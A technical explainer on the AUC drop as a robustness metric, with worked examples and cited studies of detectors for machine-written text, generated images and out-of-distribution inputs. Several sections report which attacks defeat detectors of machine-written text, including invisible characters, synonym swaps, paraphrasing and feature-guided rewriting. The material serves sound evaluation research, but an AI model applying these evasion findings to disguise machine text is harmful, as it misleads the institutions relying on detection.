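# The drop in AUC as a measure of classifier robustness, and its limits

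## What the AUC drop measures

A binary classifier is a program that sorts inputs into two classes, such as machine-written and human-written text, or scans with and without a tumour. The class it is meant to detect is the positive class, and the other is the negative class. Developers usually test a classifier on data that resemble its training data, but the inputs it receives in use can differ. People may alter them to evade detection, or they may come from a different hospital, a different camera or a later year. Robustness is how well a classifier maintains its performance under such changes.

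A common way to measure a classifier's robustness is to test it on two datasets and take the gap between the results. One is the original data, called the clean set. The other is either an attacked set, which is the same data after someone has deliberately altered it, or a shifted set, which comes from another source or another time. The idea also appears in ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, an international technical report on the robustness of neural networks. According to *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025), the report's "statistical methods" define robustness as a limited drop in performance from an unaltered reference set.

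AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (also written AUROC), is a common measure of classifier performance. The AUC drop is the AUC on the clean set minus the AUC on the attacked or shifted set. Tamponi and colleagues compare two medical-imaging studies that both rely on this drop. In the first, researchers trained a network to recognise kidney cancer in tissue slides and then attacked it with six algorithms, each at three strengths. In the second, which involved no attack, researchers trained a network on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones.

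### Scores, thresholds and the ROC curve

Most classifiers give each example a score that is higher the more likely the example is to be positive. Someone then picks a threshold, and the system flags every example that scores above it. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of positives that the system flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of negatives that it flags.

To see how the rates behave, suppose a classifier gives four positives scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and four negatives scores of 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

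| Threshold | Positives flagged | Negatives flagged | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.65 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 75% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.35 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 100% | 25% |
| 0.05 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 100% |

Lowering the threshold can only add flags, so neither rate can fall. The ROC curve plots TPR (vertical axis) against FPR (horizontal axis) for every threshold, from highest to lowest. For the eight examples, TPR rises to 3/4 while FPR is still 0, stays there until FPR reaches 1/4, then rises to 1 and stays there. The area under the curve is 3/4 × 1/4 + 1 × 3/4 = 15/16, or about 0.94.

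A classifier that scores every positive above every negative has a curve that goes straight up the left edge, and an AUC of 1. Scores that carry no information give a diagonal line and an AUC of 0.5. An AUC below 0.5 means the negatives tend to outscore the positives.

### AUC as a count of pairs

The AUC of 15/16 can also be calculated without a curve, as the fraction of positive-negative pairs in which the positive has the higher score. Four positives and four negatives make 4 × 4 = 16 pairs. The positives at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 score higher than all four negatives, and the positive at 0.4 scores higher than every negative except the one at 0.6. The positive therefore has the higher score in 15 of the 16 pairs.

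AUC always equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive outscores a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting half. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, introduced this interpretation to radiologists, building on earlier work in signal detection. They stressed that the proof doesn't assume any particular distribution of scores, including the bell curves that many readers of ROC studies distrusted. They also showed that counting such pairs gives the Wilcoxon (or Mann–Whitney) statistic, an old test of whether one group tends to have higher values than another.

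Hanley and McNeil give an example with many ties. A reader rated 109 CT images on a five-point scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal"; 51 of the patients had the disease and 58 did not. That gives 2,958 pairs. The diseased patient's image got the higher rating in 2,487 of them, and the two ratings were equal in 310. Counting each tie as half a win gives 2,642, and 2,642 / 2,958 is an AUC of 0.893. A smooth curve fitted to the same ratings gave 0.911. Hanley and McNeil attribute the difference to the coarse scale, so the two AUCs used to calculate a drop should come from the same method.

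Suppose an attack lowers the scores of the four positives in the small case from 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4 to 0.7, 0.5, 0.35 and 0.25, while the negatives' scores stay the same. The positive at 0.7 still scores above all four negatives, the next two score above three each, and the last scores above two. The positive therefore scores higher in 12 of the 16 pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.75. The AUC drop is 15/16 − 12/16 = 3/16, or about 0.19.

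The whole drop in AUC comes from three pairs whose order reversed. The second and third positives fell below the negative at 0.6, and the fourth fell below the negative at 0.3. The first positive's score fell by 0.2, more than the fourth's 0.15, but this did not affect the AUC because the first positive did not fall below any negative. Its score could have fallen as far as 0.61 without changing the result.

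In symbols, let s⁺ be the score of a random positive and s⁻ the score of a random negative. Then

AUC = Pr(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ Pr(s⁺ = s⁻)

AUC drop = AUC(clean set) − AUC(attacked or shifted set)

with the same classifier, unchanged, producing the scores on both sets. The drop is thus the net share of positive–negative pairs that go from the right order to the wrong one. It can be negative, since an attack sometimes raises AUC.

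Papers report the change in AUC in different ways. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026), a study of nine detectors of machine-written text, subtracts the clean AUC from the attacked AUC, so a loss is negative. It reports −0.181 for the detector Binoculars when an attacker swaps words for synonyms, which is an AUC drop of 0.181. Other papers divide the drop by the clean AUC and report a percentage. Readers comparing two papers need to check which method each one uses.

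### A simulated detector

Eight examples are too few to show changes in AUC smaller than a sixteenth. A simulated detector is a better test case because every quantity has an exact value. The scores of its negatives follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1). The scores of its positives follow N(2,1), which has the same standard deviation but a mean of 2.

Its AUC follows in two steps. Take a random positive and a random negative and subtract the second score from the first. The difference is again normal, with mean d = 2 (the distance between the two classes) and standard deviation √2, because the variances of independent scores add up. The positive wins whenever the difference is above zero, and the chance of that is

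AUC = Φ(d/√2) = Φ(1.414) = 0.921

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. So in about 92 pairs out of 100 this detector gets the order right.

An attack that moves the positives halfway towards the negatives, to a mean of 1, reduces d to 1. The AUC falls to Φ(0.707) = 0.760, a drop of 0.161.

A detector with an AUC of 0.921 is strong for some purposes, but not if its operator can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of negatives. The threshold then has to be 2.33, the point that 1% of a standard bell curve exceeds. This is above the mean of the positives, and only 37% of them score higher than the threshold, so the detector misses almost two positives in three before anyone has attacked it. The two figures are compatible because AUC summarizes the whole ROC curve, while the TPR at 1% FPR is one point near its left edge.

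### What leaves AUC unchanged

AUC has two invariances, and between them they account for much of its appeal.

First, AUC doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. Applying a strictly increasing function to all of them, such as doubling them, keeps every pair in the same order, so AUC doesn't change. For example, the simulated detector's scores run from about −3 to 5. The logistic function turns them into numbers between 0 and 1 that look like probabilities, but the AUC is still 0.921. The ROC curve also stays the same, as long as the threshold is transformed with the scores. A threshold of 2.33 becomes 0.911 and still catches 37% of positives at 1% FPR.

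The function must be strictly increasing, because one that is only increasing, such as rounding, can create ties. If someone stores only the verdicts of the eight-example classifier at a threshold of 0.5, its clean scores become 1, 1, 1, 0 for the positives and 1, 0, 0, 0 for the negatives. The pair count falls from 15 to 12, and the attack caused the same fall. Anyone who computes a drop should check that both the clean and the attacked AUC come from raw scores. They should also check that a higher score means "more likely positive" for every detector in the comparison, as Shill and Nandi did for their nine, because reversed scores turn an AUC of 0.9 into 0.1.

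The second invariance is to prevalence, the share of positives in a population. Suppose the four negatives in the small case become forty, ten copies of each. There are now 160 pairs, the positive scores higher in 150 of them, and the AUC is still 15/16. At a threshold of 0.5, however, the classifier's false alarms increase from one to ten, while its correct flags stay at three. The invariance is useful because test sets seldom have a realistic mix of classes. A third of the source documents in Shill and Nandi's tests are machine-written, and a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images may be four-fifths positive, but neither proportion by itself raises or lowers AUC.

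This holds only if the distribution of scores within each class stays fixed. If the 36 extra negatives had all scored 0.6, like the one negative in the original four that outscored a positive, the positives would have scored higher in 123 of the 160 pairs. The AUC would have been 0.77, with the classifier and the positives unchanged.

### Why robustness researchers chose AUC

AUC was an established measure long before anyone used it for robustness. Bradley (1997), in *The Use of the Area under the ROC Curve*, examined it as a general measure of machine-learning algorithms. Two later papers on adversarial examples clearly explain the reasoning for using it to measure robustness to attacks. Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier misclassifies them. One defence is a second classifier, called a detector, that is meant to identify these inputs.

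Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019), in *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, trained such detectors against one version of an attack and wanted to know whether stronger versions would defeat them. They noted that TPR and FPR require a detection threshold, while AUC summarises performance across a range of thresholds, and they found AUC "more stable and reliable". For the finished system, which combined several detectors, they used TPR and FPR instead, and said that in practice each detector's threshold should be set by optimising a utility function.

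Sterneck, Moitra and Panda (2021), in *Noise Sensitivity-Based Energy Efficient and Robust Adversary Detection in Neural Networks*, went further and adopted AUC as their measure of robustness. They objected to accuracy because it assumes that 0.5 is the right threshold. In one of their experiments, a detector trained on one kind of attack and tested on a weak version of another had an AUC of 0.999 but an accuracy of only 0.504, about what guessing would give on a test set that was half clean and half attacked. The detector had scored nearly all the clean images below 0.001 and nearly all the attacked ones above it, but hardly any image of either kind reached 0.5. A threshold of 0.001 would have given an accuracy of over 99%.

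That result has two fair readings. For a researcher who wants to know whether the detector has learned to recognise the attack, 0.999 is the right answer and 0.504 is an artefact. But the detector would have been useless to someone who had installed it with its threshold at 0.5.

The other motive is to compare detectors, and this is the main one in recent work. *RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of attacked images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures. For the attacked images, it reports AUC and a relative version of the AUC drop. It leaves out accuracy and F1 (a score that combines precision and recall) because nobody had set the detectors' thresholds for these data. The results on clean images show how thresholds can affect a comparison. One detector had a higher accuracy than another (0.89 against 0.63) but a lower AUC (0.73 against 0.84).

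AUC makes it possible to compare detectors from different research groups in one table. The five detectors below were not used to make the attack, which could change each colour value of a pixel by up to 16 steps out of 255. Each drop is the difference between the rounded AUCs that Eddoubi and colleagues report.

| Detector | Clean AUC | Attacked AUC | AUC drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
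| AIDE | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| DDD | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| DDA | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| OmniAID | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.63 |

AIDE and OmniAID were level on clean images, but their AUCs differed by 0.45 after the attack. DDA had the best clean AUC of the five and lost more than half of it. Two of the AUCs under attack are well below 0.5, which is possible because the attack made real images look generated as well as making generated ones look real, so the detectors' rankings were mostly reversed. None of these comparisons required choosing a threshold for any detector, and a measure that required one would probably have made them less clear.

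Zhang, Afroze and colleagues (2026) give the same reason in *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II*, a study of a monitor that checks a surgical robot for tampered data. To measure how small a tampering the monitor could detect, they took the smallest one at which AUC reached 0.9. A measure that depended on a threshold, they write, "would confound each comparison" with the choice of that threshold. They also warn that "AUC is not a deployment figure." The monitor makes 15,850 decisions in an hour of surgery, so an FPR of 1%, which looks small on a ROC curve, would mean about 158 false alarms an hour.

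AUC measures only how well a classifier's scores rank positives above negatives. It ignores the actual values of the scores, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors, and the AUC drop ignores them too. The drop measures how much of this ranking an attack or a distribution shift has destroyed. If an attack lowered the score of every example by the same amount, the AUC drop would be exactly zero, even if the old threshold no longer caught anything and the scores no longer made sense as probabilities.

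Other kinds of damage can occur even when AUC does not drop. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) looked inside the small language model GPT-2 for internal signals that track which person in a sentence is receiving something, and tested ten of them as monitors. Their AUC was 1.00, and it stayed there when the sentences were about new places and objects and when they had a new grammatical form. Yet under the new grammatical form, deleting a signal had less than half its former effect on the model's answer (0.42 against 0.89, on the model's own scale of preference between the two names). Munigety explains this by separating two uses of the signals. The unchanged AUC shows that an operator can still use them to detect whether the model is keeping track of a certain name, but it doesn't measure how much switching a signal off would change the model's answer.

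## Choosing what to attack in the test set

An attacked test set starts as a copy of the clean one. Whoever builds it has to choose which class to alter, which attacks to use, how strong to make them, whether the attacker may adapt to the classifier, and whether to keep each attacked item paired with its clean original. Each of these choices can turn a large AUC drop into a small one or a gain.

### Altering one class or both

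A one-sided evaluation alters only one class, usually the positives, and scores it against the unaltered other class. A two-sided evaluation alters both. Most studies of machine-written text have been one-sided because the person with a motive to evade a detector is the one submitting machine-written text. Shill and Nandi object that people also correct and reformat their own writing after they finish it, and that invisible characters can get into it.

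To measure what the one-sided design misses, they applied the same attacks to human and machine text and calculated two AUCs for each. Write H and M for the clean human and machine texts, and Hₐ and Mₐ for the same texts under attack a. Then

one-sided AUC = AUC(H, Mₐ)

two-sided AUC = AUC(Hₐ, Mₐ)

They ran nine detectors on two collections of documents, RAID (a text corpus, unrelated to the image benchmark of the same name) and DetectRL, taking 1,440 human and 720 machine texts from each. They used eleven attacks on the RAID texts and seven on the DetectRL texts, six from DetectRL and one from RAID, for a total of 162 combinations of detector and attack. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of one half of the clean human texts, checked it on the other half, and then kept it fixed. At this threshold, the detector Binoculars flagged 6 of the 720 clean human texts in the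 second half. After an attack that inserts invisible characters, it flagged 886 of the 1,440 human texts.

A simpler detector scores a text by the probability a language model assigns to its words. The same attack raised this detector's one-sided AUC from 0.752 to 0.996, as if it had made machine text almost perfectly detectable. But the two-sided AUC was 0.576, little better than guessing, and the threshold flagged 98% of the altered human texts as machine-written.

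The invisible characters had raised the scores of both classes. Shill and Nandi measure such shifts in units of the clean gap between the average human and machine scores, and for this attack they give 2.3 units for human text and 1.4 for machine text. In the simulated detector, whose classes are 2 points apart, those shifts move the mean of the negatives from 0 to 4.6 and the mean of the positives from 2 to 4.8. The altered positives are now 4.8 points above the clean negatives, so the one-sided AUC is over 0.999. But they are only 0.2 points above the altered negatives, so the two-sided AUC is 0.556. The old threshold of 2.33 flags 99% of the altered negatives. These two shifts alone produce nearly the same pattern as the real detector.

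The one-sided AUC was higher than the clean AUC in 39 of the 162 combinations, and significantly higher in 31. When Shill and Nandi altered both classes, none of these gains remained significant, and the two-sided AUC was significantly lower than the clean AUC in 93 combinations. They also rebuilt the detector Fast-DetectGPT on a larger pair of language models, which raised its clean AUC on RAID from 0.828 to 0.854 but did not protect it against attack. The share of human texts it flagged after the invisible-character attack rose from 2% to 99.9%.

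Earlier work contains gains in AUC under attack that may have the same cause. *Stumbling Blocks* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested detectors of machine-written text against twelve attacks, but altered only the machine-written texts. One detector averaged 108% of its clean AUC under editing attacks. Without altered human texts, we cannot tell whether it had become better at recognising machine text or was reacting to the edits.

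### How AUC can rise while detection falls

In Shill and Nandi's study, paraphrasing the machine texts with a program called DIPPER raised the one-sided AUC of the Binoculars detector from 0.854 to 0.935 but lowered its TPR at 1% FPR from 0.74 to 0.68. Both changes were statistically significant. AUC rose for five of the nine detectors, but TPR at 1% FPR fell for all nine.

Both can happen because AUC counts every pair, while TPR counts only the texts above one threshold. On clean data, Binoculars catches 74% of machine texts, and each of these outscores at least 99% of human texts, so together they account for about 0.74 of the AUC of 0.854. The 26% it misses contribute the remaining 0.12 or so, which means that a missed text outscores only about 45% of human texts on average, slightly worse than a coin toss. Binoculars misses more of the paraphrased texts, 32%, but by the same arithmetic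 a missed text now outscores about 80% of human texts on average.

So paraphrasing lifted the lowest-scoring machine texts above most human writing, which added many correctly ordered pairs. It also moved some high-scoring texts below the threshold. A text that falls from just above the threshold to just below it removes very few correctly ordered pairs, but it lowers the TPR as much as any other text that drops below the threshold.

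The simulated detector can do the same. Suppose an attack leaves the mean of the positives at 2 but halves their standard deviation to 0.5. Fewer positives score low enough to be confused with negatives, so AUC rises from 0.921 to 0.963. But fewer also score above 2.33, the threshold for a 1% FPR, so the TPR there falls from 37% to 26%. This fits Shill and Nandi's explanation that paraphrasing makes machine scores more uniform and leaves the paraphraser's signature on the text. Paraphrasing leaves that signature on human text too. Binoculars flagged 14% of the paraphrased human texts, and its two-sided AUC was 0.81, below the clean figure.

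### When each design is right

Two-sided evaluation is sometimes much more lenient than one-sided evaluation. DetectRL includes an attack that changes individual words. Against the word-probability detector, whose clean AUC on that corpus was 0.91, this attack gave a one-sided AUC of 0.42 and a two-sided AUC of 0.90. The two-sided AUC barely fell because the attack lowered the scores of both classes and hardly changed their order. At the fixed threshold, however, the detector went from catching 42% of machine texts to catching almost none. If only evaders make this change, the one-sided AUC is the relevant one, and an evaluator who reported only the two-sided AUC would have missed the evasion.

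The choice should therefore depend on who makes the alteration. One-sided evaluation is right for alterations that only evaders would make, such as swapping words to lower a detector's score, and two-sided evaluation is right for edits that honest users also make, such as grammar correction, reformatting and machine translation. For example, translating machine texts into another language and back raised the one-sided AUC of the detector RADAR from 0.921 to 0.956. When the human texts were translated too, the AUC was 0.554, and RADAR flagged 37% of the human texts. A school that relied on the 0.956 would seriously overestimate how well RADAR distinguishes machine text from the work of honest writers who use translation software.

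Many alterations fall in between, because all evaders make them but only some honest users do. If a share q of honest texts is altered, along with all the machine texts, then

AUC = (1 − q) × one-sided AUC + q × two-sided AUC

For the invisible characters and the word-probability detector, q = 5% gives an AUC of 0.975. This still looks excellent, although the FPR has risen from 1% to about 6%. An evaluator who doesn't know q can report both AUCs and the share of altered honest texts that the old threshold flags.

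In another version of the two-sided test, an attacker pushes each class in the direction that causes an error, instead of applying the same edit to both. Researchers use this version for out-of-distribution detectors, which flag inputs unlike anything in a classifier's training data. An attacker may want a foreign image to pass as familiar or a familiar one to be rejected. In *HALO*, Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025) attacked each class separately and then both together. The table gives their AUCs for two detectors, with a standard set of small photographs (CIFAR-10) as the familiar images and a related set (CIFAR-100) as the foreign ones.

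| Images attacked | ATOM | HALO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.914 | 0.834 |
| Foreign only | 0.498 | 0.675 |
| Familiar only | 0.033 | 0.669 |
| Both | 0.001 | 0.489 |

ATOM's developers had trained it to resist attacks on foreign images, and it kept some of its AUC under those, but it had almost no resistance to attacks on familiar images. HALO's training included attacks on both classes. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, found that two other methods, PRO and ODIN, similarly resist attacks that push scores one way but not the other. A test that attacks in only one direction can therefore make a detector look robust if its developers prepared for that direction.

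The two versions of the two-sided test can give opposite results. Lowering only the positives of the simulated detector by 1 point cuts its AUC to 0.760, as before. If an attack lowers both classes by 1, the AUC stays at 0.921. If it lowers the positives by 1 and raises the negatives by 1, the two classes' scores have the same distribution and the AUC falls to 0.5. A report that calls a test "two-sided" should therefore also specify whether both classes received the same edit or each was pushed towards the other.

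### Which attacks, and how strong

The choice of attacks can decide which detector looks most robust. In Shill and Nandi's one-sided results on RAID, synonym swaps lowered the AUC of Binoculars by 0.181, but lowered that of a trained classifier based on the language model RoBERTa by only 0.028. Inserting invisible characters reduced the RoBERTa classifier's AUC by 0.705 and raised that of Binoculars. None of the eleven attacks harmed all nine detectors.

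A test should include whatever cleaning the deployed system does before scoring. Shill and Nandi removed the invisible characters with a simple preprocessing step, and every detector returned to its pre-attack performance at the old threshold. The word-probability detector's FPR on attacked human text fell from 98% to 1%. Cleaning also reversed most of the damage from look-alike letters, but it couldn't undo synonyms, which are ordinary words. A large AUC drop from invisible characters may therefore mean only that nobody cleaned the text before the test.

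The drop in AUC depends as much on the strength of an attack as on its type. Shifting the simulated detector's positives by 1 point lowers AUC by 0.16, but shifts of 0.5, 1.5 and 2 points lower it by 0.07, 0.28 and 0.42. A paper could report any of these as "the" drop. Wang and colleagues deal with this by giving each attack a budget, which measures how much it changes the text. For edits they count the characters changed, and for paraphrases they measure how much of the meaning remains. Some detectors failed on very small budgets. DetectGPT, for example, performed worse than guessing after between two and six character edits. A budget also helps show whether an attack is realistic, since a text that has lost its meaning is of little use to an evader.

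Attacks also differ in how thoroughly they search for a damaging change. *RODEO* (2025) reports that one image detector had an average AUC of 0.874 on clean data and 0.856 under an attack without access to the detector's internals. Two stronger attacks lowered it to 0.702 and 0.693, so the AUC drop for this one detector ranged from 0.018 to 0.181 depending on the attack. In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) criticize studies of out-of-distribution detectors for using different attack settings, which makes their results difficult to compare. They propose a shared dataset of attacked images as a minimum test.

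### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed list contains attacks chosen in advance, without reference to the classifier under test, while an adaptive attacker studies the classifier and designs the attack around it. A classifier can do well against attacks that were not designed to defeat it. Wang and colleagues used a fixed list and assumed that the attacker knew nothing about the detector. Lorenz and colleagues point out a related gap in image research between attacks that aim only to fool the underlying image classifier and attacks that aim at the detector guarding it.

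An attacker who knows how a detector works can make an attack more effective and less conspicuous. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies detectors based on features extracted from a language model's internal activity. An attack guided by those features changed 6–29% of the words in a single pass, against 24–39% for unguided rewriting, yet got two to ten times as many documents past the detectors. *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (2024) reports a smaller effect for a detector of faulty products that adds random noise to each image as part of its defence. The detector's AUC fell from 0.963 to 0.813 under a standard attack, and to 0.739 under one that took the randomness into account.

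Shill and Nandi's finding that paraphrasing raises AUC needs the same caution, because they tested only one general paraphraser, DIPPER, and applied it once. They note that paraphrasers built to evade detection still work, and cite one, trained by trial and error, that reduced the average TPR at 1% FPR to 0.001.

The drop in AUC under a fixed list of attacks is only a lower bound on the worst-case drop. An attacker who may make any alteration within certain limits can use any attack on the list, so the worst-case drop is at least as large as the largest drop on the list. It may be much larger, because the list contains only a few of the allowed alterations and nobody has tried the others. The average drop over the list is an even weaker bound.

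An attacker who can choose a different attack for each item can cause a larger drop in AUC than any single attack on the list. In the small case, the positives score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and the negatives score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Suppose attack A lowers the first two positives to 0.5, and attack B lowers the last two to 0.5 and 0.25. Each attack alone reduces the number of correctly ordered pairs from 15 to 13 out of 16, an AUC drop of 0.125. If the attacker uses A on the first two positives and B on the last two, only 11 pairs are in the right order, and the drop is 0.25.

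A fixed list of attacks is a reasonable choice when nobody is trying to defeat the classifier, or when attackers have no way to study it. Lorenz and colleagues put defence against adaptive attacks at the last level of their roadmap and do not consider it the ultimate goal for out-of-distribution detectors. But a developer who publishes a detector, or lets people query it freely, should expect some attackers to adapt to it. A small drop in AUC under a fixed list is then weak evidence of robustness.

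### Bounds on the worst case

For some classifiers it is possible to bound the worst-case drop from above as well. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, did this for detectors of foreign images. They allowed an attacker to change each colour value of a foreign image by a small amount ε, and left the familiar images alone. With the foreign images as positives, let s⁺ₘᵢₙ be the lowest score that any permitted change could give a random positive, and s⁻ the score of a random negative. The worst-case AUC is then

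worst-case AUC = Pr(s⁺ₘᵢₙ > s⁻)

Nobody can calculate s⁺ₘᵢₙ exactly for a large network, because there are too many possible changes. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore approached it from both sides. For the adversarial AUC, they ran strong attacks on each image and used the lowest score that any of them found. The true minimum may be lower, so the adversarial AUC is an upper bound on the worst-case AUC. For the guaranteed AUC, they used a floor below which the score provably cannot fall, which gives a lower bound:

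guaranteed AUC ≤ worst-case AUC ≤ adversarial AUC

Subtracting each term from the clean AUC turns these into bounds on the drop:

clean AUC − adversarial AUC ≤ worst-case drop ≤ clean AUC − guaranteed AUC

The floor comes from interval bound propagation. This method replaces each colour value with the range of values the attacker could give it, then calculates the range of possible outputs for each layer in turn. The range at the last layer covers everything the attacker could achieve, but it may also include outputs that no real image produces, so the guarantee can be pessimistic.

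The table shows their results with CIFAR-10 as the familiar images, CIFAR-100 as the foreign ones, and ε = 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Outlier Exposure trains a classifier to give low confidence on foreign images, and ACET does the same with attacked foreign images. GOOD, their own method, trains the network to improve the provable floor for either 80% or 100% of the foreign training images.

| Method | Clean AUC | Adversarial AUC | Guaranteed AUC | Worst-case drop |
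|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier Exposure | 0.924 | 0.110 | 0 | 0.814 to 0.924 |
| ACET | 0.907 | 0.745 | 0 | 0.162 to 0.907 |
| GOOD, 80% | 0.856 | 0.482 | 0.423 | 0.374 to 0.433 |
| GOOD, 100% | 0.700 | 0.547 | 0.542 | 0.153 to 0.158 |

A guaranteed AUC of 0 means only that the method could not rule out a successful attack, not that one exists. ACET's drop, for example, might be anywhere from 0.162 to 0.907. GOOD at 100% has the smallest provable drop, but its clean AUC was only 0.700, so it had less room to fall and the small drop means little.

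Bitterwolf and colleagues warned that their adversarial AUCs might still be too high. One reason is that many attacks follow the slope of the detector's score to find a damaging change. The score can be completely flat around an out-of-distribution image, which leaves the attack no direction to follow and makes a weak detector look robust. To counter this, they started attacks from several points and reused changes found on other networks.

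Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) showed that the warning was justified in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, where better adapted attacks broke two published defences. They retrained ACET and ATOM, tested them on the same two image sets with the same ε, and found adversarial AUCs of 0.040 and 0.217 respectively. Part of the fall from ACET's earlier 0.745 may be due to the retraining, which they found could give inconsistent results. Their own detector combined a standard classifier with a small network that gave a provable lower bound on the adversarial AUC. With photographs of house numbers as the foreign images, it had a clean AUC of 0.983, an adversarial AUC of 0.541 and a guaranteed AUC of 0.533. The measured drop was therefore 0.442, which is large, but no attack within the same limits can raise it above 0.450.

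The later 2024 study of faulty products obtained guarantees in a different way, by averaging the detector's behaviour over many noisy copies of each image. This limits how much a small change to the image can affect the result. For images of bottles, with a moderate amount of noise, the certified AUC was 0.999 with no attack, 0.920 for changes up to a size of 0.1, and 0 for changes up to 0.2.

These guarantees apply only to the alterations that the researchers defined. A bound for small changes in colour does not protect against cropping, and it has no direct equivalent for a reworded paragraph. Bitterwolf, Meinke and their colleagues also attacked only the foreign images. Meinke and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that robustness on familiar images usually reduces accuracy, and that a familiar image with unnatural noise should arguably count as foreign. A guaranteed AUC also does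 not guarantee an error rate. Meinke and colleagues could not obtain a useful bound on the FPR under attack for any current method, including their own.

### Pairing attacked items with their originals

The last choice is whether to record which clean item each attacked item came from. If the clean and attacked sets contain different documents, some of the drop in AUC may come from that difference. When each attacked item is paired with its clean original, the alteration is the only difference between them.

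Pairs also make it possible to see how an attack works. Shill and Nandi could measure how far each class moved because they had two scores for every document. For each class they averaged the changes in score and divided by the clean gap between the classes:

shift = average of (attacked score − clean score) / (average clean machine score − average clean human score)

With synonym substitution against Binoculars, the shift was −0.74 for machine text and −0.30 for human text. The attack made both look more human, but its effect on machine text was more than twice as large. This would not have been visible from the AUC alone.

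Comparing each item with its original can also reveal mistakes in the test set. Some documents contain nothing for a given attack to change. An attack that alters numbers left 47% of RAID texts unchanged, and one that adds misspellings left 22% unchanged. The small AUC drops for these attacks are averages that include the unchanged documents. In DetectRL, Shill and Nandi traced records back to their sources and found that a third of the texts labelled human in one ready-made evaluation set were machine-written, so they built their own sample from the original corpus.

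Exact pairs are not always possible. Some of Wang and colleagues' attacks change the prompt or interfere while the language model writes, so no clean version of the finished text exists. The closest substitute is a text generated from the same prompt without the attack. Data from another hospital or another year have no clean originals either.

If an alteration changes a property that affects scores by itself, such as length, the evaluator should change that property in the other class to match. When Shill and Nandi shortened machine texts, they cut the human texts to the same lengths so that the AUC would not compare short texts with long ones. At 50 words, RADAR caught 74% of machine texts instead of 24%, a large apparent improvement, but it also flagged 61% of the human texts of that length.

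## Computing the drop and its margin of error

Once the two test sets exist, a single subtraction gives the AUC drop. But there are other ways to compare the same two AUCs, and they can lead to different conclusions. Write A for the clean AUC and B for the AUC on the attacked or shifted set. Then

absolute drop = A − B

relative drop = (A − B) / A

share of above-chance AUC lost = (A − B) / (A − 0.5)

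growth in misranked pairs = (1 − B) / (1 − A)

fall in d = √2 × [Φ⁻¹(A) − Φ⁻¹(B)]

The last formula solves AUC = Φ(d/√2) for d, the distance between two normal curves of equal width that would produce each AUC. This is exact for the simulated detector and an approximation for real ones.

| Measure | 0.99 to 0.95 | 0.75 to 0.71 | Simulated detector, 0.921 to 0.760 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.161 |
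| Relative drop | 4.0% | 5.3% | 17.5% |
| Above-chance AUC lost | 8% | 16% | 38% |
| Growth in misranked pairs | 5-fold | 1.16-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Fall in d | 0.96 | 0.17 | 1.00 |

The classifiers in the first two columns have the same absolute drop, but it isn't clear which one the attack degraded more. The strong classifier went from misranking 1 pair in 100 to misranking 5, and the weak one went from 25 to 29. The attack degraded the strong classifier far more as measured by the proportional growth in misranked pairs or the fall in d. But the weak classifier lost 16% of its advantage over guessing, and the strong one only 8%.

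The absolute drop counts the extra misranked pairs, which are 4 in every 100 for both classifiers. The relative growth in misranked pairs matters most to someone who relied on errors being rare. The fall in d measures how much closer the two classes' scores have moved, so it is useful for comparing an attack's effect on classifiers that started from different AUCs. Readers can calculate all three measures if a paper reports both A and B, but not if it reports only the drop.

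The relative drop needs the most care because an uninformative classifier has an AUC of 0.5, not 0. *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World* (Mavali, Ricker and colleagues, 2024) calls it the "AUROC Drop Ratio" and uses it to compare detectors with different clean AUCs fairly. But if an attack reduces two detectors to guessing, the relative drop is 46% for one that started at 0.92 and 29% for one that started at 0.70, even though both have lost 100% of their above-chance AUC. The Software Engineering Institute's *Measuring and Comparing Robustness of ML Algorithms Under Adversarial Attack* (2017) defines robustness as utility under attack divided by clean utility, and lets the user choose the measure of utility. For a ratio like this, AUC − 0.5 is a better choice than AUC.

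### Why a weak classifier can look robust

A classifier with a clean AUC of 0.55 can lose only 0.05 before it does no better than chance, so its absolute drop will usually be small. To see how much the clean AUC matters, suppose an attack halves d for every classifier.

| Clean AUC | Attacked AUC | AUC drop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.525 | 0.025 |
| 0.75 | 0.632 | 0.118 |
| 0.921 | 0.760 | 0.161 |
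| 0.99 | 0.878 | 0.112 |
| 0.999 | 0.939 | 0.060 |

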